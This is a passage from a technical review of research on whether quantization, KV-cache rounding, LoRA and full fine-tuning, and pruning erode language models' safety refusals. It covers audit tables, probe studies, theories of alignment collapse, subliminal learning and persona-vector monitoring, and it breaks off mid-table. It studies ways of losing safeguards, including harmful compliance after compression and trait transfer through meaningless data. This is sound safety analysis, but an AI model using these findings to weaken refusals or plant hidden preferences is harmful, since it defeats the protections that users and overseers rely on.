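The loss falls without limit as the probability of "1" approaches zero. Wee and colleagues state that a full-vocabulary version of the loss with α = 1 is lowest when the quantized model matches the chat model, but that version has the same problem. This may be why it ruined a model in one of their tests, where the model's *perplexity* rose from about 8 to 69,031. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. The version restricted to 500 tokens remained stable.

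The tests rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than rounding the weights alone. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model | Perplexity | General tasks (%) | SafetyBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 16-bit | 6.14 | 67.2 | 50.3 |
| Chat, 16-bit | 7.23 | 68.0 | 62.6 |
| Chat, nearest rounding | 118.39 | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| Chat, GPTQ | 60.80 | 36.5 | 36.6 |
| Chat, best earlier method | 8.29 | 65.3 | 57.5 |
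| Chat, contrastive method | 8.41 | 65.5 | 60.1 |

Nearest rounding and GPTQ took the safety score well below that of the pretrained model, and all the other scores fell too. The model broke down rather than reverting to its pretrained behavior, which would have given a safety score of about 50. With the best earlier method, the safety score was between those of the pretrained and chat models, as partial reversion would predict. But that model's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell to about 63%, below both the chat model (68%) and the pretrained model (64%), so ordinary loss of ability could account for both declines.

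The contrastive method helped most on this model; on Qwen2-7B, it beat the best earlier method by only 0.3 points. Wee and colleagues also chose α and the number of tokens by comparing scores on Llama-3.1-8B, where neighboring settings often differed by a point or more, so the 60.1 is probably somewhat inflated. The method gives extra weight to the tokens that chat training changed most, so it could work even if rounding does not push models toward their pretrained state.

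SafetyBench is also a flawed measure of refusal because it consists of multiple-choice questions about what is safe. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and a copy with its refusal direction removed on it, and both scored 73.9%. When the two models wrote their own replies to harmful or sensitive questions, 93.1% of the original's replies were safe, compared with 63.3% of the copy's. A model can evidently lose much of its refusal behavior while keeping its knowledge of safety. Wee and colleagues also tested resistance to harmful requests directly, but only for Qwen2-7B, where their method again did best.

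### Refusal across models and tools

Audits that cover several models can test whether refusal usually falls. Kadadekar compared 51 versions of six models, including the originals. The audit labels a version a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate falls by at least ten points while its quality score improves or stays within two points of the original's. Nine versions met this definition and a tenth came close. They included seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, whose refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points.

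The label can't show that refusal usually falls, because a build whose refusals rose can't receive it. However, two more AWQ and GPTQ builds, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost both quality and safety, so at least nine of the 11 builds lost refusals. Those nine came from five of the six models. If each model were equally likely to gain or lose refusals, five or more of the six would lose them about 11% of the time.

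The pattern across formats does not fit reversion. A coarser grid should erase more of the safety training, but the largest changes in refusal, as judged by a language model, were these:

| Format | Largest change in refusal rate in any model (points) |
|---|---|
| Q5_K_M | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 16.4 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 51.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 56.8 |

The first four are llama.cpp formats, named after their approximate number of bits. Among these, coarser rounding did more harm. But AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits did far more harm than the 2-bit llama.cpp format, so the method matters more than the number of bits.

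Some of this gap may come from differences in software rather than from rounding. Kadadekar ran the llama.cpp builds in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in others, and programs can format a conversation differently. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-1B also gained more than eight points on BERTScore, which measures how closely a reply resembles a reference answer, and rounding rarely improves a model that much. Refusals fell by 23 and 21 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B, but Kaya's AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same model, tested with other prompts and software, showed no comparable loss.

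Kharinaev and colleagues tested two models with four quantization tools. To bring out differences between the models, they selected 1,067 questions that GPT-4o classified as likely to draw a refusal. Another language model graded the replies, and its grades matched those of human experts 92% of the time. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
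| Original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

Nine of the ten builds were less safe than their originals, so it looks plausible that the small changes tend to push safety in the same direction. But of the 4-bit tools, QUIK preserved safety best for Llama and worst for Mistral. Human experts confirmed that the QUIK build of Llama had hardly changed, rating 7.8% of its replies unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the original. For Llama, QuIP# did about as much harm at 4 bits as at 2, although the coarser 2-bit grid should have erased much more of the training.

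The Mistral results also fit poorly with the reversion hypothesis. Kharinaev and colleagues chose this model as one without safety alignment, so quantization should have had less safety training to undo. Yet it lost more than Llama with three of the five builds, including 14.7 points with 2-bit QuIP#, compared with 8.8 for Llama. A general weakening of both models would explain this more easily than the removal of safety training.

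*Q-resafe* (2025) makes the strongest claim that quantization shifts safety in a consistent direction, reporting that every technique it examined made models less safe. It attributes the worst losses to a failure to preserve the models' general abilities, which again is damage rather than a return to how the models behaved before safety training.

### Fewer "unknown" answers to questions about stereotypes

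*Quantization Undoes Alignment* tested the hypothesis on social bias. Each of its 12,148 questions describes two people and asks something the description doesn't answer, such as which of them is bad with computers. The right answer is always "unknown". Three chat models answered every question five times at each of five precisions. As precision fell from 16 bits to 3 bits, the average share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, and the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

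The researchers interpret this as a return to the stereotypes of the pretraining text. Their averages suggest a simpler explanation, that the models became less willing to say "unknown" but did not favor the stereotype when they chose a person instead. Stereotyped answers gained 6.7 percentage points. Answers against the stereotype, which are all those neither stereotyped nor "unknown", gained 6.6 points, rising from 6.1% to 12.7%.

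The paper's main evidence is the share of questions that never drew a stereotyped answer at 16 bits but did so at least once after rounding:

| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

These questions started at zero, so their rate could only rise. The questions that had always drawn a stereotyped answer did so only about 71% of the time at 3 bits. Rounding disturbed both groups, and the total rose largely because far more questions had started at zero. The loss of "unknown" answers was still a one-sided shift, and it grew as the number of bits fell. At 4 bits, some general quality was also lost, since perplexity rose by 2.8 to 10.5%, not by less than 3% as the abstract states.

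Hua and colleagues found no common direction in the changes in bias scores in their larger study of 50 quantized models. After correction for multiple testing, 11.4% of the changes were statistically significant, and those changes centered on zero. The overall score on the same family of questions about stereotypes barely changed.

The two studies collected answers differently. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* had models reply with the letter of an option, and they usually chose "unknown". Hua and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the full text of each option. This method gave "unknown" almost no chance of being selected, so it couldn't show whether quantization made models choose it less often. Hua and colleagues also stopped at 4 bits, whereas the largest changes in the other study appeared at 3 bits.

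### Refusals lost without changing the weights

Refusal can collapse under rounding even when the safety-trained weights don't change. As a model writes, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token at every layer. This *KV cache* can take up a lot of memory, so some systems round it. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested the effect of this rounding in 11 chat models whose weights remained at 16 bits. Rounding the cache cannot return any weight to its pretrained value, so reversion in the strict sense is impossible.

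Some models nevertheless lost most of their refusals. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 90.3% of the harmful requests it had originally refused, Mistral-7B with 15.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B with 0.8%. Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3%. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

The researchers trace much of this to *outlier channels*. A channel is one position in the list of keys or values, and a few channels have a far wider range than the rest. Suppose one channel spans 30 units, another spans 1, and both share a 4-bit grid. The grid's 15 steps must cover 30 units, so each step is 2 units wide, and nearly all of the narrow channel's numbers round to one or two grid points. If the narrow channel had its own grid, each step would be 1/15 of a unit, which is 30 times smaller, and the channel's average squared error would be 900 times smaller. If refusal depends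 on narrow channels, sharing a grid with wide channels can ruin it, even when the wide channels have nothing to do with safety.

The repairs support this explanation. Giving each group of 64 channels its own grid reduced Gemma's loss of refusals at 2 bits from 92.0% to 2.7%. This hardly helped Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits, but keeping its first two layers at 16 bits reduced the loss from 90.3% to 1.9%. The number format also matters. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with an 8-bit format available in the serving program vLLM, compared with 0.2% in a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit values.

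Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, attribute the collapse solely to whether the channels that carry refusal are also outliers. Their full results fit this explanation less neatly. In one test of Llama-3.1-8B, separate grids for groups of 64 channels increased the losses by 46%, which the researchers attribute to refusal being spread over many layers. None of the 11 models clearly fell into the predicted class where refusal sits in the outlier channels. The measurement used to classify Gemma rests on about three changed replies.

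These loss rates count only refusals that became compliance. A separate test measured refusals of harmless prompts. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had originally refused, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. It had largely lost the ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, whereas a model returning to its pretrained behavior should refuse both kinds less often.

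### Why the audits disagree

The choice of prompts may explain much of the apparent tendency for refusals to fall. When a model refuses nearly every prompt in a test, refusals have far more room to fall than to rise, so the test will tend to find a decrease, whatever the cause. In the cache study, for example, Llama-3.1-8B originally refused 484 of the 520 blunt harmful requests. In Kaya's test with disguised requests, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied 45% of the time, which left plenty of room for refusals to increase, and they did.

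Studies also label replies differently. Kadadekar measured the refusal rate of one 4-bit build of Mistral-7B both by searching for refusal phrases and by asking a language-model judge, and the two results were 65 percentage points apart. The losses of 12 to 68 points seem to come from the phrase search, because the largest change measured with the judge for any GPTQ build was 51 points. All ten flagged builds stayed in the same category under a second judge, so it is fairly certain that the losses occurred. Their size is less certain, and comparing it with results from other audits is risky.

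A sharper test of reversion would include the pretrained model. Researchers could give the same prompts to the pretrained model, the chat model and the 4-bit build, then check whether the build's changed answers match the pretrained model's more often than answers changed by random errors of the same size do. The prompts should include harmless requests that the chat model wrongly refuses. If quantization causes reversion, the build should answer more of those, but Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B refused more harmless requests than the original when they were written in the style of the disguised ones.

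## Low-rank fine-tuning as many steps in one direction

Rounding changes a model's weights once, while fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of tiny steps. Every step adjusts the weights to make the training replies more likely, so the steps tend to add up instead of canceling out.

In their study of harmless fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues trained each adapter for 200 steps of eight examples each, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0002 and then declined to zero. Their optimizer, AdamW, moves each trained number by at most roughly the learning rate in one step. A number that always moved the same way could therefore end up 0.02 from where it started, compared with typically only 0.0017 for one that moved up or down at random. Real training falls between the two, because the updates from different batches partly cancel out.

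### What an adapter can change

An adapter of rank 16 adds BAx to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input. Ax is a list of 16 numbers, one for each row of A, and BAx is the sum of the 16 columns of B weighted by those numbers. The change to that layer's output is therefore a combination of the same 16 directions for every prompt, and it is zero when x is at right angles to every row of A.

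A low-rank adapter concentrates its effect on a few input directions and has little effect on most others, while rounding errors of the same total size spread their effect much more evenly. Suppose a rank-16 adapter and a set of independent random errors each change a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by a total norm of N. Both alter the output by about N/64 for a typical input of length one. But the random errors can't alter it by much more than N/32 for any such input, while the adapter must alter it by at least N/4 for some.

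Training determines which directions those are. The matrix B starts at zero, so A has no gradient at first and only B changes. If Q is the gradient of the training loss for the full matrix and η is the learning rate, one plain gradient step makes BA equal to −ηQAᵀA. This is the step full fine-tuning would take, restricted to the 16 random input directions in A. Later steps also adjust A, so the adapter can come to respond to the inputs that matter for the training data.

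An adapter doesn't weaken refusal just because it is low-rank. Sixteen random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space capture on average only 0.4% of the squared length of any given direction, such as the refusal direction. Full fine-tuning, which doesn't limit rank, weakened refusal more than LoRA did in the two models where Cao and colleagues compared them. After full fine-tuning on instruction data, the models complied with 41 to 84% of harmful requests.

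Safety training seems to work through a few directions. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that the resulting weight change acts mainly along a small number of input directions and mainly on unsafe prompts. Making this change larger than training had made it left a weakly trained model more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe prompts. If a change along a few directions can strengthen refusal, an opposite change could plausibly weaken it.

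### Which harmless data weaken refusal

Cao and colleagues count a model's refusal as weakened if its harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points, which happened in 84 models. Of these, 57 were LoRA versions of the seven main models. Each dataset below was used to train 21 LoRA versions, three for each main model.

| Training data | Content | Versions with weakened refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 |
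| Dolly | General instructions | 18 |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 |
| GSM8K | School math problems | 3 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 |

The other 27 cases consisted of all 18 fully fine-tuned models and nine of the 15 versions of an eighth model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. Median compliance rose by 22 points with Alpaca, 22 with Dolly and 15 with Code-Alpaca. All three GSM8K cases came from OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points.

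It is still unclear why instruction data do more harm than exam questions. Perhaps a model can learn to solve math problems through changes that take effect mainly on math problems, while Alpaca covers so many kinds of request that the easiest change is a general readiness to answer. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that training a model not to refuse harmless requests can also make it less likely to refuse harmful ones.

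The shared objective makes a shift likely, but the size of the shift depends partly on chance. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In four of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds weakened refusal and others did not.

### Requests the model still recognizes as harmful

A model that refuses less may have stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained *linear probes* on each original model, using 432 requests of each kind. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights chosen so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones low. The researchers then applied the same probes, without retraining them, to the fine-tuned models on 288 new requests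 of each kind.

They took readings at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token before the reply, where the model computes the reply's first word. The table shows how well the frozen probe separated the two kinds of request, measured as the gap between their average scores divided by the spread. The values are medians relative to the original model, so 1 means the probe separated the requests as well as it did there.

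| | Last token of the request | Last token before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Separation where refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Separation where refusal held | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Harmful requests the probe missed where refusal weakened | at most 3% | 39% |

At the end of the request, the distinction between harmful and harmless requests was still present in every fine-tuned model, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was at least 0.9987 in all of them.

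Just before the reply, the harmful requests moved toward the harmless side, while the harmless ones did not move. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, the bank-robbery request fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca. After training on GSM8K, it scored 1.01 and the model still refused. No harmless request crossed to the harmful side in any fine-tuned model, so the shift was one-sided rather than a general blurring of the two groups.

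The drift also correlated with behavior. Models that kept less of their separation tended to show larger rises in harmful compliance, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 models and between −0.93 and −0.69 within single models. However, the same level of remaining separation did not correspond to the same rise in different models. Some versions of Gemma-3-12B kept only 0.42 to 0.50 of their separation with a rise of at most 8 points, while versions of Qwen3-32B kept 0.57 to 0.76 with rises of 11 to 20 points.

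Much of the movement happened early. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, the median separation had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, and it ended at 0.45. Compliance had risen by 9 points at step 25 and by 22 at the end. It may have lagged because many refusals started with wide margins, so the activations had to move some way before the reply changed.

The requests that the models stopped refusing had drifted furthest, to a median of 0.39 on the same scale, compared with 0.62 for those they still refused. The original model's scores were poor predictors of which requests these would be, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.68. By contrast, 4-bit rounding broke the original model's weakest refusals. The two findings may be compatible, since a probe score is not a margin, but they suggest that fine-tuning does more than reverse refusals that were already close to failing.

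Several checks limit what the probes can show. Fine-tuning changes this last token in general, since a probe for whether a request was long or short also lost separation there, falling to 0.72 where refusal held and 0.58 where it weakened. A harmfulness probe refitted to each fine-tuned model kept 0.67 of its separation where refusal had weakened, so part of the frozen probe's loss came from information that had been rearranged but was still present. On requests from other sources, where the probes were already less accurate, separation at the end of the request fell to 0.84.

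The reading before the reply also seems to measure the model's inclination to refuse more than the harmfulness of the request. In the original models, it flagged 47 to 83% of a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful, while the reading at the end of the request flagged only 1 to 6%. The strong correlation is therefore partly between two measures of refusal, one inside the model and one in its replies. It shows where the model changed but not why, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that the drift causes the compliance.

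Even so, the probe predicted behavior much better here than the refusal projection, which predicted it poorly in Kaya's 4-bit builds. One reason may be that compliance varied more here, since a relationship is easier to see when the differences are large. Fine-tuning raised compliance by more than 60 points in some models, while none of Kaya's builds shifted it by more than 18.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, report that a model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless prompts can disappear. They fine-tuned guard models, which screen requests for other models, on 2,000 Alpaca examples. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to zero, and the distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts fell to 0.00. But none of its replies counted as refusal or compliance, so the model had probably just stopped working.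 The test used only 20 harmful prompts and classified the replies by keywords. A second guard model, WildGuard, went from refusing 35% of the prompts to 5% while the distance between its averages rose slightly, which is closer to the pattern in the chat models.

Longer training doesn't always reduce refusal further. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for four chat models on five harmless datasets, with five passes through each. Harmful replies generally became more common in the first two passes and less common later. The two largest models ended with about as many as they started with. Steps add up only while the gradient points in the same direction, and the gradient changes as a model fits its training data.

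### Why a random step should miss refusal

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) begin *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* with an argument that training on harmless text shouldn't affect refusal. They measure a skill, such as refusing harmful requests, by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal replies. If the original model is already ideal, a small weight change Δ reduces this average by about ½ΔᵀFΔ. Here F is the *Fisher information matrix*, which describes how sharply the probabilities of replies change as the weights move in each direction.

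Their theorem considers a step of length η in a completely random direction. With n weights, the expected loss is

expected loss ≈ (η²/2n) × (sum of the diagonal entries of F)

Suppose a model has a billion weights and refusal depends on 100 directions, each with curvature λ. A step of length η along one of them weakens refusal by ½λη². A random step of the same length weakens it on average one ten-millionth as much, because almost all of the step goes in directions that don't affect refusal.

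A huge number of weights protects a model against a random step of fixed length, but not against rounding, where the typical error in each weight doesn't shrink as the number of weights grows. If every weight has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the squared length of the whole error is about nσ². Substituting this for η² cancels the n and leaves ½σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries, as in the earlier formula for curvature.

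Experiments suggest that fine-tuning affects safety differently than random weight changes do. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites a study in which random changes within a certain range, called a safety basin, left safety intact, but fine-tuning moved the weights out of that range. The basin's width depends on the direction of the change. *AsFT* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B stayed safe much farther along the direction associated with its alignment than along one obtained from harmful fine-tuning.

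*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that harmless fine-tuning within a basin should damage existing capabilities no more than random noise does, and reports experiments that support this. The result may not hold for refusal, since a model can lose its refusals while keeping its abilities.

### How curvature could bend the path

Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can start out at right angles to the sensitive directions and still curve into them. Let q be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and K the matrix of its curvature, both at the original weights. If training follows the gradient in a smooth path, the weights after a short time t have moved by about

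−tq + ½t²Kq

The first term is the initial direction of travel. The second appears because the gradient changes as the weights move. The theory makes three assumptions:

1. *Low-rank sensitivity.* A few directions account for nearly all of F.
2. *Initial orthogonality.* The gradient q has almost no component along those directions.
3. *Curvature coupling.* The vector Kq does have a component along them, with a size of at least γ when weighted by the sensitivity of each direction.

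Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, that both start at zero, and only b affects refusal. Let the fine-tuning loss be −a − cab. At the start, only a has a nonzero gradient, so training appears to leave refusal alone. But as a grows, it creates a gradient for b. After time t, a is about t and b is about ½ct². If moving b reduces refusal by ½λb², refusal has fallen by about λc²t⁴/8.

The same calculation works for any number of weights. Drift into the sensitive directions grows as ½γt², and the loss is half the square of the drift, or γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the drift by four and the loss by 16. Springer and colleagues conclude that a defense that only keeps the first training steps away from the sensitive directions will eventually fail, and they describe the loss of alignment under these conditions as inevitable.

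### Weak points in the theory

This argument depends mainly on curvature coupling, which the paper assumes. If q would miss a few directions among billions by chance, so would Kq, unless something links the fine-tuning task to refusal. Springer and colleagues don't identify such a link. They also don't measure γ, because they think it would take too much computation with current methods. The theory shows how harmless training could affect refusal, but not that it usually does so this way.

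The proof of the t⁴ law also has a gap. The formula ½ΔᵀFΔ leaves out terms that can grow with the cube of the distance the weights travel. That distance is roughly proportional to t, so the omitted terms can be as large as a constant times t³. Early in training, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the proven lower bound on the loss can be negative where the law is supposed to apply.

The law could still hold if the initial movement had exactly zero first-order effect on the replies. Their probabilities would then change only in proportion to t², and the loss would grow as t⁴ at most. But the initial movement can also have a second-order effect on the replies, which is also proportional to t² and could cancel the effect of the drift.

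Another strong assumption is that the original model is already ideal at every skill. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the original Ministral-8B complied with 24.3% of harmful requests. If refusal isn't at its optimum, its gradient may not be zero, and fine-tuning can weaken refusal in proportion to t from the first step.

The timing of the change fits this simpler account better. In Cao and colleagues' runs, the first 25 steps made up about 22% of the total learning rate. Under a t⁴ law, about 0.2% of the final loss would have occurred by then, but compliance had already completed about 40% of its rise. This test isn't decisive, because the law describes log-probabilities and covers only the start of training. Still, the shift began quickly and then slowed, while the law predicts a slow start.

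The loss can't explain which way the model's behavior shifts. It counts any departure from the ideal replies, so moving along a sensitive direction raises the loss by the same amount whether the model becomes more compliant or refuses too much. A tendency toward compliance has to come from somewhere else, most likely the training data, in which every request gets an answer.

### What the overlap score measures

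*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* tests the first assumption and a simpler prediction. To check for low-rank sensitivity, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe replies, compressed the gradient for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers, and used these compressed gradients to estimate F. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. But if each reply supplies one gradient, the estimate can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096 for any model, so some of the low rank comes from the small sample.

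They then calculated an *overlap score* for each fine-tuned model, which is ΔᵀFΔ with the compressed weight change as Δ. Another language model rated replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). These are the average ratings:

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
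| Dialogue summaries | 1.10 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
| 100 GSM8K problems | 1.10 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 3.42 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 2.92 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 1.18 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 3.86 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| Harmful requests and answers | 4.89 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 3.98 |

The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the Llama adapters left it unchanged. The high ratings for Qwen3-1.7B after 100 math problems also differ from Cao and colleagues' results, in which training on GSM8K rarely weakened refusal. The smaller model may be more fragile, or the judge may have wrongly rated poor answers as harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered safety prompts with a single letter, and that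 a safety classifier labeled many of these replies unsafe.

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was higher for bad advice and explicitly harmful data than for most of the harmless data. It failed on the selected Alpaca examples, which are the kind of case the theory was meant to explain. Their content is harmless, but they raised the harm rating to about 3.7 in both models.

With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that adapters add strong new directions to the weight matrices, so a matrix F computed from the original model no longer describes sensitivity well. They also suggest that an adapter's limited form makes the curvature term more important. The paper tests neither explanation directly.

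Even when the score works, it tests little of the theory. It uses the total weight change after training, so it doesn't show whether the weights reached the sensitive directions immediately or through curvature. It also grows with the square of the weight change, so a longer or more aggressive run can raise it even if the change is no more closely aligned with refusal. Like the loss it approximates, the score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether refusal became stronger or weaker.

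### Shifts along other trait directions

Fine-tuning can move a model along directions other than refusal. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil or sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). They reported that shifts along these vectors during fine-tuning correlated strongly with changes in the matching traits, including unintended ones.

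*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find such a vector. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to show its opposite. A judge model scores the replies, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or don't fit the prompt. As with the refusal direction, the persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of replies. Researchers can then compare the projection of the model's activations onto this vector before and after training.

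This method assumes that a direction keeps its meaning as the weights change. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found some support for this in OLMo-3-7B, where usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their final versions, but two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016. So the vectors changed a good deal but kept a substantial part of their original direction.

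Later results are mixed on whether vectors can be used to measure a model's behavior as well as steer it. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tested seven trait directions on models that gave advice. The impolite direction identified contemptuous replies almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98), but the sycophantic direction barely distinguished replies that pushed back against the user from those that didn't (AUROC 0.57). One fine-tuned model moved 1.5 to 2.4 standard deviations toward impolite, apathetic, evil and humorous at once. A single change in tone could cause several of these shifts, so movement along the "evil" direction doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become malicious.

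*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses the idea to monitor a model during training. It takes seven fixed trait directions from the original model and measures drift along each at every saved checkpoint. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a map of traits made in one model still applies after fine-tuning.

### When meaningless data produce an aligned step

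Fine-tuning steps can move a model toward a trait even when the training data have no visible connection to it. The clearest example is subliminal learning, which produced the panda preference in Masud and Shefa's rounding experiment. Cloud and colleagues identified the effect in 2025 and proved a theorem about why it occurs.

Suppose that a teacher and a student start from the same weights and that training has moved the teacher by a small amount Δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how each output responds to each weight. One gradient step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

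Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so to first order the student never moves away from the teacher's change. It moves toward that change unless the change has no effect on the outputs in question. If the teacher's change came from one small step to reduce some loss, the student's step will tend to reduce that loss too. This holds for any inputs, including random noise.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyze a simple demonstration in which a teacher network learns to recognize handwritten digits. The teacher also has extra outputs that its training ignores. A student network with the same starting weights as the teacher sees only random noise and learns to copy those extra outputs, yet it becomes much better than chance at recognizing digits. The digit outputs and the extra outputs depend on the same inner layers, so learning to copy the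 extra outputs also changes the digit outputs. This works poorly with too few extra outputs, because they give the student too little information about how the teacher changed.

The theorem covers only one step, but real training takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that later steps need not stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. A larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first but can reduce the share of that change the student recovers.

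In language models, the effect depends on many weak signals adding up. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran a similar number-sequence experiment with various animals, training each student on 10,000 examples with a rank-8 adapter. Telling the teacher to love an animal had shifted its average activations in one direction, and training gradually moved the student's activations the same way. Undoing the student's shift along the direction it had learned removed more than half of its new preference.

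At the start of training, the gradient had a small but consistent component along the teacher's direction. Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each trained number, let this component build up. Plain gradient descent reached a similarly low training loss without producing the preference, because a few numbers with very large gradients dominated its steps. Blank and colleagues note that another team did produce the preference with plain gradient descent after tuning the settings, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result.

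The preference also did not appear under full fine-tuning in any of the three models tested, whereas full fine-tuning on ordinary instructions weakened refusal more than LoRA did. A weak signal hidden in number sequences may accumulate only under an adapter's low-rank restriction, while thousands of direct answers to requests supply a much stronger signal.

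## Pruning and activation edits: random and chosen changes of the same size

Researchers can use pruning and activation edits to test whether the size of a change matters more than its location. They can change part of a model at random, then make a change of similar size to a part they have chosen. If size matters more, the two changes should affect refusal about equally.

### What pruning deletes

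Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. This can be a poor choice, because a small weight that multiplies a large input can contribute more to the output than a large weight that multiplies a tiny one. *Wanda*, a popular pruning method, takes the inputs into account. It runs sample text through the model and gives the weight in row i and column j of a matrix W the score

score = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

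where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the norm of the values that input j takes over all the sample tokens. Within each row, Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores. With invented input norms, the three example weights would score as follows:

| Weight | Norm of its input | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.137 | 1 | 0.137 |
| −0.052 | 10 | 0.520 |
| 0.081 | 2 | 0.162 |

Magnitude pruning would delete −0.052 first, while Wanda would keep it and delete 0.137. Wanda's choice depends partly on the sample text. If an input is active mainly during refusals and the sample contains no refusals, the input's norm will be low, and Wanda may delete weights necessary for refusal. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore uses two kinds of sample text, one aimed at safety and the other at general performance.

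Deleting a weight w changes it by exactly −w, so pruning, unlike rounding, always moves weights toward zero. To first order, the deletions change a behavior score by minus the sum of gᵢwᵢ over the deleted weights, where gᵢ is the derivative of the score with respect to weight wᵢ. Choosing weights by size doesn't obviously push the score toward refusal or compliance, but choosing them by gᵢwᵢ would.

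Deleting the same number of weights can also produce errors of very different sizes. The table shows the norm of the error as a share of the norm of all the weights, assuming the weights follow a bell curve.

| Change | Relative size of the error |
|---|---|
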